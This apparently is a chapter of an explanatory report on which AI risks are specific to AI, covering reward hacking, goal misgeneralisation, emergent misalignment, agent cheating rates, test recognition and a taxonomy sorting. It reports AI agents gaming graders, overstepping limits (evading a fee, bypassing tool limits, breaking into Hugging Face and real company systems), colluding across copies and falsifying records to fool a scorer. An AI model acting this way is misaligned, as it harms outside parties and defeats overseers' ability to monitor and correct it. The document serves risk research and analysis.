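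Another reply is that AI systems that faithfully served their users would warn them about the danger and help them resist it. This is plausible for dangers that one person can avoid, but less so when competition causes the problem. A faithful system might correctly advise a company's owner to replace the staff before a rival does, and if every owner followed such advice, they could end up in a society that none of them wanted. Governments could still agree on limits, perhaps with the help of faithful AI advisers, provided they acted while voters still had influence.

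The argument also depends on AI replacing people in nearly every important role. Earlier machines replaced many workers but always left institutions dependent on the rest. If AI does the same, the risk is only an amplified form of unemployment and inequality. If AI can replace nearly everyone, none of the comparators poses the same risk. Software written line by line can't exercise the judgement of a whole civil service, biotechnology isn't designed to, and a traditional corporation can't do without people because it is made up of them. The risk would then be AI-specific, even though companies and governments would bring it about through ordinary decisions to save money.

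Laws could slow the process by requiring companies and public bodies to keep people in certain jobs. This would preserve some human influence only if those people understood the decisions and could stop them. An official who approves whatever an AI system recommends protects the public much less than a bank clerk who refuses to forge a signature.

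## Goals acquired in training

A learned agent gets its aims from training, and nobody can confirm what they are by reading its weights. An aim here is an outcome that a system keeps steering towards when the obstacles change. A chess program aims to win, whether or not it has feelings or awareness.

Training can give an AI system an unwanted goal if the score rewards the wrong thing, as the bank's sales targets did (reward misspecification). This can also happen when the score is right, if a different goal earns the same score during training (goal misgeneralisation).

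### When the score is wrong

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a score (the reward), and an algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) retells an early example from a boat-racing game. The boat was supposed to complete the course, but it could also score by collecting power-ups, and it ended up speeding in circles to collect them. Simple systems like this one found such tricks more or less by accident, and training then reinforced them.

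Designers can also build a flaw into the score without noticing. OpenAI wanted to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, so it built a reward model, a second model that scores ChatGPT's answers. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. ChatGPT learned to mention them, OpenAI used some of those answers to train further models, and several versions mentioned goblins excessively.

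### When the score is right

The standard example of goal misgeneralisation involves a small neural network playing an arcade game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Agents scored 10 points for reaching the coin and could score only that way, so the score measured exactly what the researchers wanted. In the training levels, however, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

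The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the right end of the level. Running right and fetching the coin had earned the same points throughout training, so the score did not favor either behavior, and running right was apparently easier to learn.

To test whether the agent was heading for the wall, the team made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the system that estimates future points gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so even in this small system, two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

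*CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, found that an agent that ignored the coin would still bump into it in 55.5% of levels. The normally trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better. Anyone who saw only the number of coins collected might have wrongly concluded that the trained agent was trying to get the coin and often failing.

Langosco and colleagues also gave a formal definition, which separates an agent with the wrong goal from one that is merely lost. Take the path the agent follows in the new levels, written τ, and compare two explanations of it:

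- p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if the agent is seeking some goal. It is an average over all the goals under consideration, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand.
- p_dev(τ) is the probability of the same path if the agent is following a fixed pattern of moves that seeks nothing, again averaged over the possible patterns.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent scores badly on the intended goal and its behaviour τ is, on average, more probable under a model of a goal-seeking agent, p_agt(τ), than under a model of a device without goals, p_dev(τ). In a simple grid world, comparing these probabilities gave a 99.99% probability of goal-seeking for an agent that went to where its goal used to be, and about 7% for one that had memorised its moves and got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in large, complex environments, so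 developers can't use it to find out what a language model is pursuing.

The distinction matters because greater ability helps an agent that lacks competence but can make one that pursues the wrong goal worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions. Better predictions will probably make it more competent, but if it judges those results by the wrong standard, they also help it reach the wrong goal.

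### Two aims behind the same behaviour

Language models have a less visible version of the CoinRun problem. A model that does what its developer intends and a model that does whatever its grader rewards will give the same answers as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. (The grader is the automated process that scores the answers.)

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, a grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then got a coding task that they could complete only by breaking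 a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run, so the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it had learned about the grader. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, so the gap is more informative than any single figure. The trend varied between tasks, and the result comes from unfinished versions of a model that OpenAI had not yet given any safety training.

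When the grader rewarded honesty, the late version kept its promise 91% of the time. Only comparison with a second copy, which was given the opposite information about the grader, showed that this honesty depended on that information.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior far outside that task, whereas a faulty tax rule in a payroll program makes only the tax wrong. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws and found that the models then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment and published the work again in *Nature* in 2026.

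*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which models were trained on the same flawed code, but with the code presented as material for a security course. The broad misalignment seen without that framing largely disappeared. Since the code was unchanged, the misalignment must have come from the apparent purpose of writing it.

Other training data can have the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity towards honesty as it wrote. This raised the honesty score above its original level,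 but 20% to 25% of answers were still misaligned.

One explanation is that training data serves as evidence about what kind of author a model should imitate. An author who hides flaws in code is probably careless or malicious in other ways too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this explanation by identifying a pattern of internal activity associated with a character, or "persona", that the model could already produce before the narrow training. Blocking the pattern during that training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untouched model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases.

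Both the explanation and the measurements are still disputed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that scores shift substantially when a different judge rates the same answers, and that the usual test can't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The effect also varies between questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict which questions would produce misaligned answers from the model's internal activity before the narrow training. These findings don't invalidate the control experiment with the security course, but they are a reason to distrust small differences between percentages.

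Most of these experiments used data chosen because it was bad. A study from Anthropic is closer to what could happen by accident. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model in 80 of the company's own training environments where they knew a model could cheat. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks in simulated security tests. Afterwards, it attacked outside companies' systems to steal an answer key, and gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it.

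The damage was limited. The model behaved well in tests without a clear grader, and the team found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself. But this also made the problem hard to detect, because ordinary behavioural tests showed little wrong.

### How often current agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

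| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank among the leaders means little. The gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be due to chance, and two of Google's models are more than 50 percentage points apart.

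Such differences seem to come more from how developers train their models than from how capable the models are. The UK's AI Security Institute reached this conclusion in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in security exercises, with no clear trend as models became more capable. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

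Telling a model what is forbidden can reduce cheating but does not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions. The models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with a list of banned behaviour and a threat of automatic failure, although four models cheated more when warned. In an older test by the evaluation group METR, which Rogero reproduces, a request to use only methods that the designer had probably intended raised cheating from 80% to 95%. Instructions are one of many influences on a trained system, and developers find out how strong an instruction's effect is by testing it.

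These rates measure behaviour, so they can't show which aim produced it. The agent that deleted the other team's file may have learned to put the task above everything else, or it may have misjudged whether anyone needed the file. A developer would want to correct these two faults differently.

### Sheepdogs, foxes and diesel cars

Many of these problems also occur without AI. Employees game their targets, as those at Wells Fargo did, but investigators can ask them why. Living things resemble trained models more closely, because their drives also come from a selection process that leaves no written explanation.

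Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which favours traits that leave more descendants. People mostly care about things that used to go along with having descendants, such as food and love. A taste for sugar was useful when fruit was the sweetest food available, but it does harm where sweets are easy to buy. As in CoinRun, the drive matched what was being selected for only while the environment stayed the same.

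Breeding is a fairer comparison to training than evolution is, because breeders, like developers, want a particular result and may not get it. Breeders selected border collies for their skill at herding sheep, but some collies chase cars. These dogs are quick and attentive but pursue the wrong target, and no one could have discovered this by examining their DNA.

Breeding for a single trait can also have broad effects. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes for tameness alone, and after some generations many of them also had floppy ears and patches of white fur. Later researchers pointed out that some of these traits were already present in the farm foxes he started with. The persona experiment suggests something similar about language models, since the narrow training apparently brought out a character that was already there.

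Finally, a single flaw can be present everywhere in ordinary software. Volkswagen installed its emissions-cheating program in about 11 million diesel cars.

Each feature of a learned aim therefore has a precedent, but no single precedent has them all. Volkswagen's program was identical in every car, but engineers could find it in the code. A collie's urge to chase cars is hidden until it sees one, but the next collie may not have it, and the damage a dog can do is limited. A model's learned tendency is both hidden and identical in every deployment, so a hospital and a bank that use the same model both get that tendency, whatever they use the model for.

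Two features of AI models contribute to the harm. Developers cannot read a model's aims, which would let them correct a bad one before release. Every copy has also learned the same aims, so a customer cannot detect a bad one by comparing copies. The risk counts as AI-specific because it combines these features, which is a narrower claim than saying that only AI has ever acquired a goal nobody chose.

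Models are also easier to study than animals or employees in some respects, because researchers can give identical copies of a model opposite beliefs about what is rewarded and compare what they do, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. Researchers may therefore be able to study a model's aims through experiments even when they can't read those aims directly.

### Are these ordinary engineering defects?

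Moody (2026) objects in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that calling AI agents "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. A sceptic could go further and argue that a "wrong goal" is just a dramatic name for a kind of defect that engineers know how to fix.

Good evidence supports this view. Langosco and colleagues themselves classify goal misgeneralisation as a failure to cope with conditions unlike those in training, which is one of the oldest problems in machine learning. Højmark and colleagues mention a system that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them. The system chose no actions, and few people would say it had a goal.

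The failure in CoinRun was also easy to fix. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent fetch coins from anywhere. If one company can reduce cheating to 0.8% of runs, a rate of 62.8% looks more like poor engineering than a fundamental feature of learned agents.

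However, the researchers could fix CoinRun because they had built in the flaw and knew that the coin's position was the misleading clue. The developer of a language model has to guess which clues it may have picked up. Varied training also works only if the wrong aim sometimes leads to a lower score. Højmark and colleagues argue that this condition may not hold for a model that pursues the grader's approval, because if it correctly predicts what the grader wants, it loses no points in any environment the developer adds.

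Partial fixes can also hide the misalignment that remains. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an earlier Anthropic study of a model that had learned to cheat. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned when programming. Another remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was allowed, so that cheating no longer meant breaking the rules. This remedy resembles the security course version of Betley and colleagues' experiment. Rogero calls the remedy one of the more successful measures, but says that it has gaps and that researchers don't understand well why it works.

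Trials can help developers judge models without knowing how they work, provided that the trials vary what the model has learned about who is scoring it and how. The late version of o3 kept or broke its promise largely according to what it had learned about the grader. Medicine gives the sceptic a better comparison than software does, because doctors relied on experience and trials to use general anaesthetics for well over a century without knowing how they worked. But an anaesthetic's effect doesn't depend on what the trial's organisers hope to see.

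In 2026, Anthropic revised its explanation of why its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises that a mistake had left connected to the internet. It first attributed the break-ins mainly to operational failures, but after closer study it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away signs that the systems were real. Anthropic does not consider this a new kind of misalignment. In a simulated version of one exercise, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Claude Mythos 5, which is the kind of improvement a sceptic would expect. But Anthropic searched its training data and past models for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause, and its tests before release had not indicated a problem this serious.

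## Agents that act on their own, run as many copies and recognise tests

A model with a bad aim does little damage if it only answers questions, because a person has to read the answer and act on it. An agent can pursue the aim without that person. It may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at its work, run alongside thousands of copies of the same model, and behave better in tests than in real use. Older technologies have done similar things. Trading programs have placed orders without a person reviewing each one, computer worms have copied themselves, and some diesel cars have detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. Whether each property counts as specific to AI therefore depends on how closely the older case matches it.

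### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI and studied the records of about 1,300 agents.

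The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation.

Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents were posting there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

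The agents were quite well organized. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents posted "hold" and "veto" messages to avoid spoiling each other's work, although one agent waited only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead with a risky plan. Others volunteered for experiments that would help the group but were likely to ruin their own results.

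In the reasoning they wrote before acting, 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour showed an interest in the program that would score their work. An AI model sorted the agents' reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the results closely. Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, says in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents took less than four hours to find a way to work out any flag. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so hundreds of them attacked a company to get around that check. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

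### Acting without a human decision at each step

Someone who gives an agent a task chooses the goal but leaves most of the steps to the agent, so longer tasks give it more chances to do something the person would have forbidden. If each step independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being something forbidden, a 500-step task has a 39% chance of including at least one such step (1 − 0.999^500). A person could approve every step, but few people would read the later requests as carefully as the first.

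Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases of its Claude models overstepping, some of them on US government websites. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude exploited a flaw in a university's server, searched a state agency's database without paying the fee, and sent an invented tip to a police department. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. As Rijo points out, Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of cases or the share of runs in which they occurred, so it is evidence that such actions can happen but not of how often they do.

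The unpaid fee is the most useful of these examples because a conventional program for downloading records would have stopped at the payment page and displayed an error message. Claude found another way to get the data without paying, although nobody had told it to avoid the fee or written code for doing so.

A computer worm and a criminal group are the nearest comparators for the larger incident. Each matches some of the facts:

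| Fact about the break-in | Would a worm match it? | Would a criminal group match it? |
|---|---|---|
| No person approved the individual steps | Yes | No, the members are people |
| The participants chose a target outside their instructions | No, its code determines what it attacks | Yes |
| They divided up the work and changed their plans | No | Yes |
| Over 50 had joined within three hours | Yes | Rarely |
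| About 95% were copies of one model | Yes, all copies of one program | No |
| Some gave up their own chances to help the rest | No | Sometimes, out of loyalty or fear |
| They were trying to get a better test score | No | No, the usual motives are money and politics |

A worm spreads without human decisions because its author made them all in advance. Criminals can respond to surprises, but they make each decision themselves. The agents at OpenAI responded to surprises without a person deciding anything. Many of them noted that the attack was outside their task, and one gave its reasons for carrying on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

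Stopping the attack also differs from stopping a worm. Removing every copy of a worm ends the outbreak, but the agents' habit of leaving messages came back with the next batch of agents. On 4 July, before the break-in, agents caused so much traffic that one of OpenAI's internal systems went down. OpenAI replaced the system two days later, which erased the messages that agents had been leaving there. It started new agents on 7 July, and within a day some of them were leaving messages again. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May.

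Acting without step-by-step approval is therefore a generic property, which autopilots and computer worms also have. It becomes part of an AI-specific risk when the system uses what it has learned to work out the steps itself. Some remedies for older technologies still apply. Disconnecting a computer can stop a worm from spreading, and Anthropic has similarly switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring works.

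Agents' actions are harder to review because there are so many of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 records for break-ins during its security exercises and found three. It later found a fourth in records that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, which was more than any human staff could have read. This search found no other incidents as serious.

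### Many copies of one model

Copies can fail together without communicating. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures could become correlated in the same way if essential institutions depend on shared AI models. Conventional software already has this risk, and AI amplifies it by extending it to work that needs judgement.

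Copies can also affect one another. The MIT team's taxonomy has a separate subdomain for dangers from interactions among AI agents, which researchers often call "multi-agent risks". These risks are not new, as the stock market had a serious case in 2010.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. US regulators traced the start of this "flash crash" to an investment firm that was using a program to sell contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster still. At the worst point, some companies' shares sold for a cent. An automatic five-second pause in trading of the contracts stopped their price from falling further.

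Multi-agent risks are not unique to AI if the term covers any case where "several automated agents together cause harm that none would have caused alone". That description fits the flash crash, in which each program did roughly what its owner had designed it to do and the crash came from the way the programs interacted. Without the word "automated", it would also fit a bank run.

The mechanism at OpenAI was different, however. The trading programs influenced each other only through orders and prices, and none of them could suggest a joint project or persuade another program to take a loss for the others. They also came from rival firms, while nearly all the agents on the message board were copies of one research model, which OpenAI had not intended to release. (The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.)

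Being copies seems to have helped the agents cooperate. METR noticed that agents immediately understood messages that looked far too cryptic to make sense alone, and suggests that copies of the same or similar models on similar tasks share a lot of context. Two agents also separately came up with the idea of a personal mailbox, about five hours apart. But similarity may not be the main reason they cooperated, because a researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. In the four break-ins that Anthropic studied, by contrast, a single copy of Claude acted alone and never tried to coordinate with other agents.

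Human conspiracies are limited by the chance that someone will inform on the others, and running many copies of one model may also remove that safeguard. Suppose 700 people join a plot and each independently has a 1% chance of going to the police. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^700, or less than one in 1,000. With 700 copies of a model, the chances are not independent, because whatever keeps one copy silent is likely to keep the others silent too. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did, partly because some of them saw no way to reach one.

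At least one copy recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them joined in. The few dissenting copies didn't stop the attack or tell anyone outside about it.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

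The part of this risk specific to AI is cooperation between agents that nobody arranged. Unlike shared faults and runaway interactions, it requires agents that can understand one another's proposals and have learned to pursue something together.

### Recognising a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to recognise when they were being tested. In the laboratory test, a car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. When the software detected these conditions, it ran the emissions controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by driving cars on the road with measuring equipment on board.

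A language model can learn a similar pattern without an engineer programming it. Tests of AI systems often look artificial, perhaps because the company in the scenario doesn't exist or the opportunity to cheat is too convenient. A model trained on text that includes descriptions of such tests can recognise these clues. If good behaviour was rewarded mainly in situations that looked like tests, the model may have learned to behave well only in those situations. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warn that developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release.

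Recognising a test is harmless if the model behaves the same way outside it, as an honest driver does with or without a speed camera. The problem is a model that behaves differently when it isn't being tested, and a developer who has only test results can't see that difference.

Many industries judge safety by testing a sample. A car maker crashes a few cars to learn how well the rest will protect their passengers, and a drug company tests a few tablets from each batch. Both assume that the sample behaves in the test as the others will in use, which is reasonable because a tablet can't detect that it is being tested. Test recognition undermines this assumption for AI, because the copy in the laboratory may behave differently from the copies in use. Without it, sampling should suit AI even better than cars or tablets, since every copy of a model has the same weights and one could represent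 them all.

A simple calculation shows how misleading the results can be. Let *p* be the share of real situations in which a model misbehaves and *r* the share of tests it recognises. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognises, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use, then

measured rate = *p* × (1 − *r*).

In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 5% of cases in ordinary use, but it recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. The tests then show misbehaviour in 0.5% of cases, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate. Developers can't correct for the error unless they know what share of tests the model recognises, and a model that recognises a test doesn't always mention it.

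People also behave better under inspection. A restaurant may clean its kitchen before an announced visit, so inspectors arrive without warning. The European Union similarly responded to the Volkswagen scandal by speeding up the introduction of on-road emissions tests. Developers can do something similar by building tests from real requests and monitoring models after release.

These methods work less well for AI. Volkswagen's software checked a few signals that engineers had chosen, but a model might respond to any detail of its instructions or surroundings, and its developer doesn't know which details to disguise. Testing in real use can also be dangerous. A road test releases some extra fumes, whereas testing whether an agent would attack a company requires giving it a real opportunity to do so.

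Developers also need models to tell real systems from simulated ones, so that the models take care with the real ones. In the security exercises that led to Anthropic's break-ins, Claude's instructions wrongly said that it was in a simulation without internet access. A model that could never tell the difference would make such accidents more likely, but recognising a real system may not be enough to prevent them. Anthropic edited the record of one incident so that it pointed more plainly to a real system. Given this version, Claude Mythos 5 admitted that real harm was more likely, but it still took offensive actions.

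Developers can partly get around this problem by reading the written reasoning of current models. The agents at OpenAI went to great lengths to make the records of their actions look innocent to the scorer, and about 7% of the records that METR studied contained falsified results. But the agents did little to disguise their reasoning, where they discussed cheating openly. One explanation METR considers is that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning, so they have had less pressure to make it look good. As long as models leave their reasoning undisguised, developers can sometimes see from it that a model has recognised a test, which the officials who tested Volkswagen's cars had no way to do.

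Misleading tests have caused harm without AI, as when cars passed emissions tests but exposed people to more pollution on the road. The cause is specific to AI when a system learns through training to behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, because there may then be nobody who planned the deception and no line of code that can be deleted to stop it.

### One property or a combination

Of the three properties, test recognition has the strongest case for being specific to AI, because it interferes with the main method for discovering what a model has learned. Software in Volkswagen's cars also recognised tests, but it only hid a fault in the car. Test recognition becomes a different kind of problem when the behaviour it hides is also learned and nobody knows what to look for.

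The Hugging Face incident allows a similar check on the other two. If a person had been approving each step, the attack would probably have ended when an agent first asked to use stolen login details. A single agent would probably have achieved less, since METR thinks that even one running for a long time could not have reached some of the group's milestones. Programs written line by line would have kept trying the impossible task or given up, because nobody had written instructions for recruiting hundreds of helpers. Each property therefore contributed to the harm, as the rule about details requires. However, autonomy and copying without learned aims would have been something like a computer worm.

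The most difficult counterexample is a criminal gang that controls a network of infected computers. The computers supply thousands of identical copies that act without approval at each step, and the gang supplies aims, plans and skill at avoiding inspection. Together they have nearly everything that OpenAI's agents had. But the aims and plans belong to people, so if the police arrest the gang, the infected computers may keep running but won't select new targets. Removing the lead agents would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, because any other copy could have taken over the role. OpenAI had the simpler option of deactivating and encrypting the research model, but that works only while the developer controls every copy of the weights.

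## Sorting the categories of the major taxonomies

Sorting a complete taxonomy is a fairer trial of the substitution test than sorting chosen examples, because it includes the categories that are hard to classify. Chosen examples can make AI look entirely new or entirely familiar. The MIT team's Domain Taxonomy suits this purpose best because its 24 subdomains draw on 74 earlier frameworks.

Many of the subdomains cover several dangers, and a comparator may fit some of these and not others. The table below therefore uses two readings:

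- On the strict reading, a category is AI-specific only if no comparator fits any of its main dangers.
- On the lenient reading, a category is AI-specific if AI materially changes the mechanism of at least one of those dangers. A change is material if the comparator's usual remedy is no longer enough, because the system learned its behaviour or acts on its own.

Privacy, for example, is an amplified risk under the strict reading because databases also leak data. It is AI-specific under the lenient reading because a model can retain data it has memorised after its developer deletes the source.

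The classes are the author's own judgements. Slattery and colleagues did not sort risks this way and might well disagree with some of the results. Where a row has two classes, the strict one comes first.

| Category | Closest comparator | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination | Corporations | Amplified or AI-specific | Employers have always discriminated, but nobody wrote the model's rule |
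| 1.2 Toxic content | Internet | Amplified or AI-specific | Websites can delete known posts, but a model can write new ones |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | Biotechnology | Amplified | Drugs tested mainly on men have the same fault, and better data helps in both cases |
| 2.1 Loss of privacy | Software | Amplified or AI-specific | Databases leak too, but deleting a record doesn't remove it from a trained model |
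| 2.2 Attacks on AI systems | Software | Amplified or AI-specific | Many of the weaknesses are ordinary, but no patch fully stops prompt injection |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | Internet | Amplified or AI-specific | Web pages contain errors, but a model can invent one without a mistaken author or a bug |
| 3.2 Loss of a shared reality | Internet | Amplified | People already choose news and forums that agree with them |
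| 4.1 Mass disinformation and surveillance | Internet | Amplified | People plan the campaign, and AI does more of the work |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Biotechnology | Amplified | A person still decides to attack |
| 4.3 Fraud and scams | Internet | Amplified | The victim still trusts an impostor |
| 5.1 Excessive trust and unsafe use | Software | Amplified | Children grew attached to virtual pets in the 1990s |
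| 5.2 Loss of human agency | Corporations | Amplified or AI-specific | Large organizations already decide for people, but they need people to run them |
| 6.1 Concentrated power | Corporations | Amplified | Monopolies are old, but one model can serve many industries |
| 6.2 Inequality and worse jobs | Software | Amplified | Programs already replace workers, but in fewer kinds of work |
| 6.3 Devaluation of human work | Corporations | Amplified | Fashion chains already sell cheap imitations of designers' work |
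| 6.4 Competitive races | Corporations | Generic | Companies rushed out unsafe products before AI |
| 6.5 Governance failure | Corporations | Amplified | Rules often lag behind an industry, and AI changes quickly |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | Software | Amplified | AI uses the same resources as other computing, but more of them |
| 7.1 AI systems with conflicting goals | Corporations | AI-specific | Training can leave a lasting goal that nobody chose and nobody can read |
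| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | Biotechnology | Amplified or AI-specific | A person can misuse them, but a misaligned system can use them too |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Software | Amplified or AI-specific | All software fails, but a learned failure has no faulty line to correct |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency | Corporations | Amplified or AI-specific | Companies keep secrets, but full access to a model still doesn't explain its decisions |
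| 7.5 AI welfare | Biotechnology | Amplified or AI-specific | Engineered animals can suffer too, but training shapes an AI system's signs of distress |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | Software, corporations | Amplified or AI-specific | Markets crash and companies collude, but learned agents can do so without anyone arranging it |

### How far the totals move

Only one category, AI systems with conflicting goals, is AI-specific on the strict reading. On the lenient reading, 12 categories are AI-specific, which is half of the taxonomy.

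| Reading | Generic | Amplified | AI-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 22 | 1 |
| Lenient | 1 | 11 | 12 |

The gap is just as wide when the categories are weighted by their number of entries. Slattery and colleagues assigned 1,506 database entries to the subdomains. If every entry takes the class of its subdomain, 7% of the entries are AI-specific under the strict reading and about 58% under the lenient reading.

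A campaigner and a sceptic could therefore use the same table to claim, without lying, that AI poses twelve new kinds of risk or only one. The totals differ so much mainly because the categories are broad.

The category of attacks on AI systems includes both generic and AI-specific hazards. It covers ordinary flaws in chips and software libraries as well as the poisoning of training data, which is impossible without a model. The MIT category of false information is also mixed. NIST's narrower category, confabulation, has an AI-specific cause, but the MIT category also covers answers that are wrong because the information behind them is out of date, a fault that any web page can have.

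A broad category is less likely to be AI-specific on the strict reading, because the comparators are more likely to fit some part of it. It is more likely to be AI-specific on the lenient reading, because it is more likely to include at least one danger that needs AI.

Disputes over single rows matter much less. Unequal performance is classed as amplified on both readings because a developer can collect more data from a neglected group, just as a drug company can enrol more women in its trials. Giving more weight to the difference between a misled scientist and a badly trained model would raise the lenient total to 13. Loss of human agency counts as AI-specific only if AI might replace people in nearly every important role. Without that assumption, the total falls to 11. Environmental harm could also be classed as generic, since AI changes only the amount of electricity and water that computers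 use.

### Dangerous capabilities and who uses them

The MIT team originally put "dangerous capabilities" in the same category as conflicting goals, then separated them because what a system can do is different from how it behaves. The new category still combines misuse with misalignment. Skill at finding flaws in software, for example, causes harm only when it is used, and the category doesn't specify whether a person or an AI system uses it.

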